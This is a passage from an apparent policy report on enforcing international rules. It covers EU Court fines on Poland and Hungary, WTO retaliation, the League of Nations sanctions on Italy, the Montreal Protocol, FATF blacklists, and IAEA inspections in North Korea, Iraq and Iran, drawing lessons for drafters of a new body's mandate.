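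A second dispute cost Poland much more. In October 2021 the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day because Poland had not suspended a new chamber for disciplining judges. Poland again refused to pay, but in July 2022 it replaced the chamber with another body. The Court considered this a partial improvement and halved the penalty in April 2023. By the final judgment that June, the total had reached about €556 million. The Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery grants and loans until Poland changed its rules on judges, so the daily penalty was probably the smaller incentive.

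Hungary had made it almost impossible to apply for asylum on its territory. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that this broke EU law, but Viktor Orbán's government kept the policy. In June 2024 the Court found that Hungary was "deliberately evading" the rules and ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, according to TRT World's *EU's top court fines Hungary $216M for not following asylum laws*. Orbán's chief of staff then threatened to offer migrants free one-way transport to Brussels. The government refused to change the law, and the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. By June 2026 the penalties had cost Hungary €930 million, according to Népszava's *Több mint 300 milliárd forintba került eddig az Orbán-kormány riogatása a menekültekkel*.

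Péter Magyar's party won the April 2026 election, but the penalty continued because it applies to the state, whichever party governs. Magyar promised to settle the dispute while keeping strict border controls. Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate* reported that in July he demanded the money back and said he expected to get it because the EU budget needs a unanimous vote. His reference to the vote was close to a threat of retaliation. He also argued that European migration policy had become stricter since the judgment. New EU asylum rules had applied since June, but Magyar Nemzet's *Örökké fizetünk?* (2026) pointed out that this was unlikely to reopen the case. The Court revises a judgment only when someone discovers a decisive fact that already existed when the judgment was given.

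Hungary and the Commission were close to an agreement by early December, according to Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026). Two of the disputed measures were due to expire at the end of the year. Magyar had earlier suggested suspending them briefly, reasoning that Hungary would meet the conditions if different rules applied for even one day, and could then introduce an equally strict system that EU law allowed. The Commission still insisted on full compliance with the judgments. By then the penalty had reached about €1.1 billion, including the lump sum.

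The Hungarian case shows that a body can collect a penalty in full without changing a government's policy. Orbán's supporters liked the border policy, and the whole country bore the cost, a little under 0.2 percent of GDP a year. The penalty gave his successor, Magyar, a reason to negotiate, but it took an election to bring in a government that wanted to. Such a persistent penalty can also make compliance harder for a government that might otherwise cooperate. Magyar had to look for a way to comply without seeming to give in to Brussels on migration.

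### Retaliation under WTO rules

The WTO authorises retaliation almost automatically but lets the state that won the dispute decide whether to use it. The retaliation must not exceed the harm the breach causes that state, and arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount.

The EU banned hormone-treated beef, and kept the ban after the WTO ruled in 1998 that it lacked a proper scientific basis. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, but arbitrators set its annual loss at $116.8 million. In July 1999 the United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on that value of European goods, including Roquefort cheese. The EU accepted the tariffs and kept its ban. The two sides did not settle until 2009, when the EU agreed to admit more beef from cattle raised without hormones and the United States agreed to phase out the tariffs.

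Tallberg uses this case to argue that WTO penalties compensate the injured state but do not deter, because a state can accept them and continue the breach. By April 2000, governments had refused to comply with four of the WTO's 32 final decisions. The ceiling on penalties is a weakness when a breach benefits one state more than it harms another. But it also let the EU keep a food rule its public cared about in exchange for a known penalty, and the dispute did not spread to the rest of transatlantic trade.

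A different weakness appeared in December 2019. Since then, the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, because any WTO member can veto appointments and the United States blocked new ones, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers. The WTO cannot authorise retaliation while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses a case can now block authorisation indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case the EU brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

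Some WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate without WTO authorisation if an opponent blocks a case by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. The WTO's system of adjudication was meant to replace this kind of unilateral retaliation.

### Choices for the drafter

| | EU deficit fine | EU Court penalty | WTO retaliation |
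|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Council finds no effective action | A state disobeys a judgment or a temporary order | A state does not carry out a ruling in time |
| Voting rule | The fine stands unless a qualified majority rejects it | No vote, because judges decide | Members authorise it unless all of them object |
| Size | A small share of GDP | Depends on seriousness, duration and ability to pay | Equal to the harm |
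| Cap | 0.05% of GDP every six months | No fixed limit on the total | The complainant's yearly loss |
| Collection | The state pays | The state pays, or the Commission deducts the sum from EU funds | The complainant raises tariffs |

The trigger for an automatic penalty should be something that outsiders can verify and the government controls, such as submitting false figures or refusing an inspection. If the trigger depends on the state of the economy, the penalty will eventually fall on a government that has done its best. The EU Court usually imposes no penalty in its first judgment against a state, so that a government that misread the law has time to correct its mistake.

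A reverse majority helps only if it covers every step before the penalty. Under the 2011 deficit rules, ministers could still refuse to find a breach, and the Commission could recommend a fine of zero. At the WTO, one member could prevent appeals from being heard by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. The mandate therefore needs deadlines for each step and a way to fill vacancies when members cannot agree. If it allows a penalty to be suspended on humanitarian or economic grounds, it should also require published reasons and a date for the penalty to resume.

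The right size for a penalty depends partly on who decides whether to impose it. The EU threatened fines of up to 0.5 percent of GDP for breaking its deficit rules but never imposed one, while judges made Hungary pay more, relative to the size of its economy, than the Commission has proposed for Bulgaria. A body that relies on ministers may do better with a small penalty that rises if the breach continues. A penalty equal to the harm suits rules on which governments reasonably disagree, but it is a poor choice where the harm is hard to price or cannot be undone.

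A cap on penalties reassures governments that are deciding whether to join, but a determined offender can pay the capped amount and keep breaking the rules. Capping the penalty for each period rather than the total, as the deficit rules do, keeps some pressure on such a state. The mandate should also let the body reduce the penalty for partial compliance, as the Court did for Poland. It should say how long compliance must last before the penalty ends, because otherwise a government may try to end it by suspending the violation for one day.

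Deducting a penalty from money the body owes the offending member is simpler than asking the member to pay, but few international bodies distribute funds on the EU's scale. Others would have to collect deposits from members or withhold services they value.

A mandate can combine the two types of penalty. It could make small, capped penalties automatic for clear breaches, and require a vote of the members on any penalty severe enough to cause lasting harm if the finding were wrong. A powerful member might still escape the severe penalty, but its allies could no longer spare it the small one by doing nothing.

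## Getting other states and markets to apply the penalty

A body that holds a member's deposit or pays it subsidies can punish it by keeping the money. A body without such funds usually has to ask its other members to stop trading with the offender or lending to it, which costs them money too. Suppose 50 states can each join an embargo at a cost of 2, success is worth 5 to each of them, and each state that joins raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. One state's participation is then worth 10 to the group (50 × 5 × 0.04) but only 0.2 to the state itself, a tenth of the cost of joining.

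Whoever drafts an international body's rules can require members to apply a penalty, or choose a penalty that members gain from applying. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, relied on its members' legal duty to take part when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, on 3 October 1935.

### The League's embargo on Italy

Under Article 16 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was considered to have committed an act of war against all the others. The other members were not automatically at war with it, but they had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The penalty was automatic on paper, but in 1921 the League's Assembly, in which every member had a seat, adopted guidelines that let each member decide whether a breach had occurred and allowed economic measures to be phased in.

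According to the minutes in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, fourteen governments on the League's Council agreed on 7 October that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Instead of holding a vote, the president of the Assembly then invited objections and counted silence as agreement. No state could therefore block the finding, but a state that objected could stay out of the sanctions. Austria and Hungary dissented along with Italy, and Albania declined to endorse sanctions. Hungary said that losing its exports to Italy would upset its finances, and Albania cited its alliance and trade with Italy.

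The other League members agreed to stop selling arms to Italy, lending to it and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of some war materials, including rubber, aluminium, iron ore, nickel, tin and pack animals. To share the cost, they promised to replace Italian goods with one another's products and to negotiate with any participating state that lost sales. By the end of January 1936, 50 governments had applied the arms embargo and 44 the import ban. Switzerland did not apply the import ban, and the United States, Germany and Japan were outside the League.

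Italy rushed in supplies before the trade measures took effect on 18 November. League figures in *Economic Sanctions* put Italy's foreign trade at 79 percent of normal in December and 55 percent by February. The states applying sanctions lost an average of 44 percent of their normal exports to Italy, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Effects of Sanctions* (1936). Britain's exports to Italy fell from £6.2 million to under £0.5 million over seven months, but *Big Trade Losses* (1936) reported its trade minister's warning that sanctions did not explain the whole fall. Although the sanctions hurt Italy, they also benefited governments that refused to join. The Manawatu Standard's *Sanctions Policy* (1936) noted that Austria and Hungary sold more to Italy than before.

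### The missing oil

The banned exports did not include oil, coal, steel or pig iron. Members had mostly chosen materials that they themselves supplied, and Time's *The League Sanctions* reports that others blocked a British move to stop all sales to Italy. The Canadian delegate proposed adding the missing goods, and in November a League committee agreed in principle to do so once "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective" existed. By then Yugoslavia had secured an exemption for about 1,600 wagons a year of lignite, a low-grade coal. In December the Canadian government disowned its delegate's proposal.

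Another reason for holding back, besides trade losses, was that Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany, as Ristuccia explains in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. In December, the French premier, Pierre Laval, tried to prevent any discussion of oil while he was promoting a settlement that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia. The committee postponed the oil embargo indefinitely, according to *Oil Embargo*.

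In February 1936 League experts concluded that an oil embargo applied by every supplier would take full effect in three to three and a half months. The United States had provided only 6.6 percent of Italy's oil between 1931 and 1934, but it exported far more than Italy needed. An embargo by League members would therefore work only if the United States kept its sales to Italy at their old level; otherwise it would just make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to get.

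On that estimate, an oil embargo that began with the other trade measures would have taken full effect around the end of February, about two months before Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an embargo on 2 March, when it could no longer have taken full effect before June. In April, he told Parliament that the question was still with a League committee (Hansard, 1936).

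Benito Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Italy had oil stocks for two and a half to three months, so a withdrawal that quick is implausible. Ristuccia calculated in his working paper that an embargo on crude oil by the League alone would have failed. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), finds that a wider embargo, including fuel oil and refinery residues, could have succeeded if the United States had merely held its exports at peacetime levels. A ban on crude alone would have missed most of Italy's oil, since crude made up only about 220,000 of the roughly 3.8 million tonnes it bought in 1935.

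The League ended its sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1936) reported that South Africa wanted to continue them whatever the consequences, but Britain and France had already given up. Mussolini had used the sanctions to rally support at home, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*. Italy obtained relief without complying, and still announced its withdrawal from the League in December 1937.

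League threats had worked before. *The Economic Weapon* describes how the threat of a blockade stopped a Yugoslav incursion into Albania in 1921, and a similar warning stopped Greece's border war with Bulgaria in 1925. But the great powers could threaten those states without risking a major war or losing an ally they valued.

### Binding orders and the veto

The founders of the UN took the decision away from individual members and gave it to the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a situation threatens the peace and can order every member to cut economic ties with a target. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

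Italy had a permanent seat on the League's Council, but its vote could not stop the finding against it. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions against itself or against other states. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests. The veto makes the Council less likely to order an embargo that a great power then undermines, but it also means the most powerful states can shield themselves and their friends from Council sanctions.

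Members bear the cost of applying sanctions, even when the order is binding. In 1971 the US Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, a British colony whose white-minority government was under mandatory UN sanctions. American industry wanted the metal, and the Soviet Union was one of the main alternative suppliers. The United States restored the ban in 1977. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state consult the Security Council if UN sanctions cause it special economic problems, but it does not promise compensation. Twenty-one states invoked it over the 1990 embargo on Iraq, and the Council had no fund to pay them.

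### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave members a commercial reason to apply its trade restrictions. From 1990 members could not import CFCs or halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from states outside the treaty. From 1993 they also could not export these chemicals to those states, and they stopped importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

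Chemical firms in member states had to cut production, and the import ban protected them from foreign rivals that faced no limits. It also gave them less reason to move production abroad. Each new member made staying out more expensive, because non-members lost another customer and supplier. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the trade restrictions are a plausible reason.

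The threat of a trade ban was weaker against China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay the extra costs developing countries faced in giving up the chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million over three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund brought in states that could have withstood the ban, and it gave poorer members a reason to stay.

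Russia was a harder case, because it had inherited the Soviet Union's membership and the ban on trade with non-members did not apply to it. In 1995 it told the other members that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending CFC production. Under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, another member, the secretariat or the state in difficulty can bring a case to a committee of ten members, which recommends a response to the full membership. Responses range from technical help to suspending rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

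In December 1995 the members supported international funding for Russia on condition that it supplied data and a plan for ending production. Over Russia's objection, they also allowed it to export the banned chemicals only to a few former Soviet states. The Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, then provided grants. In 1998 ten governments pledged about $19 million, through the World Bank, to close the remaining factories. Russia stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late.

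The money and the export limits came together, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Russia's economic collapse had also already reduced its output. Combining the two still made sense, because a trade ban alone would not have paid for new equipment, and unconditional grants would have let Russia take the money while continuing to export. The restrictions did not stop all illegal trade. In the mid-1990s, smugglers sold CFCs, some of them Russian, in the United States and Europe, where the phase-out had raised prices.

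### FATF's lists and the banks

Private firms sometimes apply a penalty that no government has ordered. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a blacklist of the worst offenders, which has included Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and a longer grey list of countries under closer monitoring. FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or stronger measures to blacklisted countries, but it makes no such request for those on the grey list.

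*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that banks and investors treat a listing as information about risk and may restrict a listed country's access to capital to protect themselves, whether or not they care about FATF's aims. To test the effect on governments, Morse statistically modeled how long states took to make terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF's standards. Listed states did so faster than unlisted ones, especially if they depended heavily on foreign bank lending.

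That pattern supports the market explanation but does not prove it. FATF chooses countries because their laws are weak, so listed states differ from the rest in ways that a model may not account for. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports preliminary results that cast doubt on the market mechanism. However, in an IMF working paper the same year, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

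Governments may also be responding to embarrassment, to pressure from FATF's powerful members, or to an exaggerated fear of how banks will react. Anyone hoping to copy the method would need to know why governments respond. A new body could easily publish a list, but banks would have little reason to act on it unless it helped them judge their own losses or legal risks.

### Weak states and bystanders

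Critics object that these lists mostly burden countries with little say over the standards. FATF has about 40 members, and most of the states it has listed were not members. The grey list has included Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, so being large or a member does not always keep a country off the list. But FATF did not blacklist Russia when it suspended the country's membership in 2023, despite Ukraine's requests.

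The harm can also reach people who have no influence over their government's laws. In 2013 Barclays, a British bank, moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including one that Somali families relied on for remittances. FATF had not listed Somalia, but the bank was worried about money-laundering rules in general, and dropping these customers was cheaper than checking them. FATF does not decide how banks respond, so it cannot cap the penalty, as a WTO arbitrator can, or direct it at the officials responsible.

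There are partial remedies. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian payments from UN asset freezes, although cautious banks may still refuse to handle them. Fairness may also affect compliance. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, supports stronger enforcement of environmental treaties but concludes that it works only to the extent that states consider it legitimate. A mandate that relies on private firms should therefore give the listed state a hearing, published criteria and a prompt review once it has made the required changes.

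### When denying access works

Denying a state access to a good, market or service pressures the state only if it values what it would lose, a few suppliers control that access, and outsiders cannot replace those suppliers.

| What the target would lose | Value to the target | Who controls it | Can outsiders replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil for Italy | High in wartime | Mostly League members | Yes, if the United States sold more |
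| CFC trade with treaty members | High for exporters, lower for states with large home markets | Member states | Less easily as membership grew |
| Credit for states on FATF's lists | High for states that borrow abroad | Large international banks | Partly, through lenders that ignore the lists |

The oil case shows why a drafter should look at spare capacity as well as market share. The United States was a minor supplier to Italy before the war, but it could have met Italy's whole demand. The prospect of an embargo also pushed up the price. Italy's wholesale index for oil products rose from 85 in June 1935 to 120 in November, which made selling to Italy more attractive to anyone outside the agreement.

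When a good has few suppliers, it is easier to agree on a ban and to notice cheating, which is one reason proposals for AI treaties often focus on advanced chips. But each supplier then has more sales to lose, so the members may need to compensate it. The members also need to act before the target can stockpile the good or develop its own supply. Italy doubled its coal production between 1934 and 1936, according to Ristuccia, although it still imported about 85 percent of its coal, and Germany was willing to keep selling.

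## Linking inspection to punishment and to relief

Italy invaded Ethiopia openly, but a government that wants a nuclear bomb works on it in secret, and outsiders can search its laboratories only if it lets them in. It will be reluctant to let them in if their findings could lead to sanctions, and it will see little point in cooperating if sanctions will continue whatever they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has faced both problems with North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

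### From inspection to sanction

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. Each member without that status signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency, under which it declares its nuclear material and inspectors check that none has gone into weapons. If inspectors find a problem, the case must go through several steps before the Security Council can punish the state.

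| Step | Who acts | What can stop the case there |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declarations and sites | Agency inspectors | The state refuses access |
| Reporting a problem | The Agency's Director General | He judges it too minor to raise |
| Finding non-compliance | The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments | Too few governments vote for it |
| Reporting the finding to the Security Council | The Board | The Board delays, since it has no deadline |
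| Imposing sanctions | The Security Council | A veto, or fewer than nine votes in favour |

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists six states that the Agency had reported to the Council by then: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He explains that the Board may report a state if the Agency "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons, so the Board does not have to prove diversion. The negotiators chose this test because inspectors are more likely to find suspicious traces than a finished bomb. It also means that a state cannot avoid a finding just by refusing access. But an innocent state that is unable to give access can also be reported, so Carlson wants the Board to investigate any reasonable explanation first.

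The IAEA can do little on its own to punish a state. Its Statute lets it cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote of its members. In 2007 the Board cut 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects, but Iran kept enriching uranium. These penalties take away only what the Agency and its members have supplied, and a government that can build its own enrichment plant can usually manage without those things.

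### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The Agency's samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits to declared facilities, and the Board gave North Korea a month to agree. Fifteen days later, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

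North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it took effect, after talks with the United States. The dispute resumed in 1994, when North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of past plutonium production. The United States began to seek UN sanctions and drew up plans to bomb the site. North Korea declared that sanctions would mean war, and left the Agency. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant, with the Agency monitoring the freeze. In return it would receive two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

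No UN sanctions were in force over the nuclear programme, so they cannot have produced the freeze. The threat of sanctions may have helped, but the threat of bombing and the offer of reactors came within the same few months and may have helped too. The Agency also had to wait for the inspection it had demanded, because North Korea did not have to resolve questions about its past until much of the reactor project was complete.

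The freeze stopped plutonium production at the site for eight years, but construction of the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. The Board demanded their return in January 2003, according to UN News' *IAEA board calls for DPR of Korea to comply with safeguards*. Fox News' *IAEA gives North Korea one more chance* reported that the Board set no deadline, although the Director General hoped for a reply within days. That week North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately.

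In February the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, with Russia and Cuba abstaining (The Vindicator, *NORTH KOREA Issue is sent to Security Council*). The Council did not punish the breach. It restricted missile-related trade after missile launches in July 2006, but adopted broader sanctions only in October, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea has since tested five more bombs. Because the Council imposed no early sanctions, the case does not show whether they would have stopped the programme. China, North Korea's main trading partner, would have had to apply them and was unwilling.

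### Iraq

Iraq was already under embargo when the weapons inspections began. In 1991, Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Agency was responsible for the nuclear inspections, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Before the war, routine safeguards had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, even though part of it was at a site that inspectors visited regularly.

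Iraq cooperated poorly at first. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. But the Agency dismantled the nuclear programme, and the Special Commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

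The export ban was to end if Iraq disarmed. But President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Since the United States could veto any Council decision that Iraq had disarmed, Iraq had reason to take these statements seriously.

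Extending the earlier deterrence model shows the problem. Suppose sanctions cost a state 100, full cooperation would cost it 30, and r is the chance, in the state's view, that cooperation brings relief. Cooperating is worthwhile only if r × 100 is at least 30, so r must be at least 30 percent. If r is 10 percent, the state will refuse, and if r is zero, even much harsher sanctions will not change its mind.

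In October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. They left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. A year later the Council offered a new bargain in Resolution 1284. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days once monitoring was fully running, the Council intended to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time. Iraq rejected the offer. By then it was earning money through the oil-for-food programme and smuggling, so relief from sanctions was worth less to it than it would have been in 1991.

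Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. Sanctions alone had failed to get them back for almost four years, so the military threat was probably the main reason Iraq agreed. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but asked for more time to finish their work. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had no significant stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he left other countries unsure whether he had any partly to deter Iran. Sanctions and inspections therefore seem to have kept Iraq disarmed,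 although its compliance was poor. The lack of a credible reward mattered most for disclosure, because it left Iraq with little reason to help inspectors establish that its weapons no longer existed.

### The Iran deal and the American exit

In 2003 the Agency found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. Goldschmidt, who headed the Agency's safeguards department at the time, says in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the Board did not report Iran that November mainly because Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. This supplementary agreement gives inspectors wider access. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after the suspension had begun to break down, and reported it in February 2006. Iran immediately stopped applying the protocol, so the Agency lost some of the access that the prospect of a report had helped it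 gain.

UN sanctions began in December 2006, and Iran responded by expanding its enrichment programme from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. Much heavier American and European measures roughly halved its oil exports in 2012. The following year Iranians elected a president who promised to negotiate, and the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment, which it had long opposed. Economic pressure probably helped to persuade Iran to negotiate, but Iran probably would not have signed an agreement without that concession.

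Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form used for enrichment. Sanctions relief depended on steps that outsiders could check. In January 2016 the Agency confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day.

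In May 2018 the United States left the agreement and brought back its own sanctions, although the Agency's reports showed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran thus lost much of its reward while it was complying. It stayed within the limits for another year, then responded by exceeding them in stages, even though it had also promised to keep to them in its agreement with Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in and opposed the American sanctions.

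### Restoring the UN sanctions

The 2015 agreement contained an unusual safeguard against vetoes, known as snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that if any participant notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance", the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continuation, so Russia and China could not prevent their return by voting.

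The three European governments completed the process only six years after Iran began to exceed the limits. One likely reason is that the clause restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once, which would probably have destroyed the agreement. Iran could therefore take a series of steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify that response. In 2020 the United States tried to use the clause, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the agreement.

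The clause was due to expire in October 2025. In August that year the Europeans used it, but offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September four Council members voted to continue the relief and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution therefore failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, as NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports.

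Russia and China said that the Europeans had themselves broken the agreement and so could not use the clause. They hold that all UN sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. Britain replied that the clause required only a notification from a participant. No court or arbitrator could settle the question. For the same reason, the Reparation Commission could not agree on what paragraph 18 meant.

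States could also obstruct the steps that followed snapback. By September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that should have monitored violations. On 17 September they ended the panel's mandate by vetoing its extension (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia had ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea the same way in 2024. NDTV mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team run by willing governments, like the one set up for North Korea.

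### How Iran responded on inspections

Inspectors lost access in Iran before sanctions were restored, so the restored sanctions did not cause the loss. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran told the Agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in later. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation at the end of the month, two months before the Europeans used snapback to restore sanctions. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) says Iran cited safety concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

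The sanctions may still have hurt efforts to restore access. In September 2025 Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. Iran's foreign minister pointed to that deal when he rejected the sanctions, according to SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt*. Radio Farda reported that in November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding information and access "without delay". In a note published by Mehr News, Iran's mission in Vienna later blamed European confrontation and the Board's resolution for ending the Cairo deal. This is Iran's own account, and Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites while the deal lasted.

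A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). On the same day, however, Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026) reported Iran's condition for them in *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*. No final deal followed, and the fighting had not ended by November.

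On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that this required a second resolution, 15 months after the original finding. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) adds that Russia and China could veto any that followed. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

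Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant later that month, but not the enrichment sites. In November the Agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. It does not know how much of that remains.

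Iran has linked inspectors' access mainly to the war. A deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). These statements suggest that the attacks are now a bigger obstacle to inspection than the UN sanctions, although a government that wanted to hide its uranium would have reason to say the same.

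### Do penalties drive inspectors out?

Critics of sanctions can point to several occasions when inspectors lost access because of a finding or a demand. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 when the Agency insisted on seeing the suspected waste sites. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the Board reported it in 2006, and removed 27 surveillance cameras after a critical Board resolution in 2022. The 2022 resolution imposed no penalty, so separating inspectors from sanctions would not always keep a state cooperative.

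Supporters of sanctions reply that states ignore findings that have no consequences. North Korea's behaviour after the 2003 report supports this view. But a government may also find it easier to defy inspectors when it has already decided to build a bomb, and then neither mild nor severe treatment would keep inspectors in the country for long.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we compare what a state expects to lose by admitting inspectors with what it expects to lose by refusing. Suppose a guilty state expects to lose 30 if it lets them in, because they may find the breach and members may then punish it. If it expects to lose only 10 by refusing, it will keep them out. A mandate therefore has to make a state lose about as much for obstruction as for the breach it may be hiding. The "not able to verify" test provides the necessary finding, but someone still has to act on it. Dai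 (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, similarly argues that those who can collect information about a breach may be unable to use it to change a state's behaviour. She also warns against copying the nuclear inspection system into treaties whose members have less interest in supporting it.

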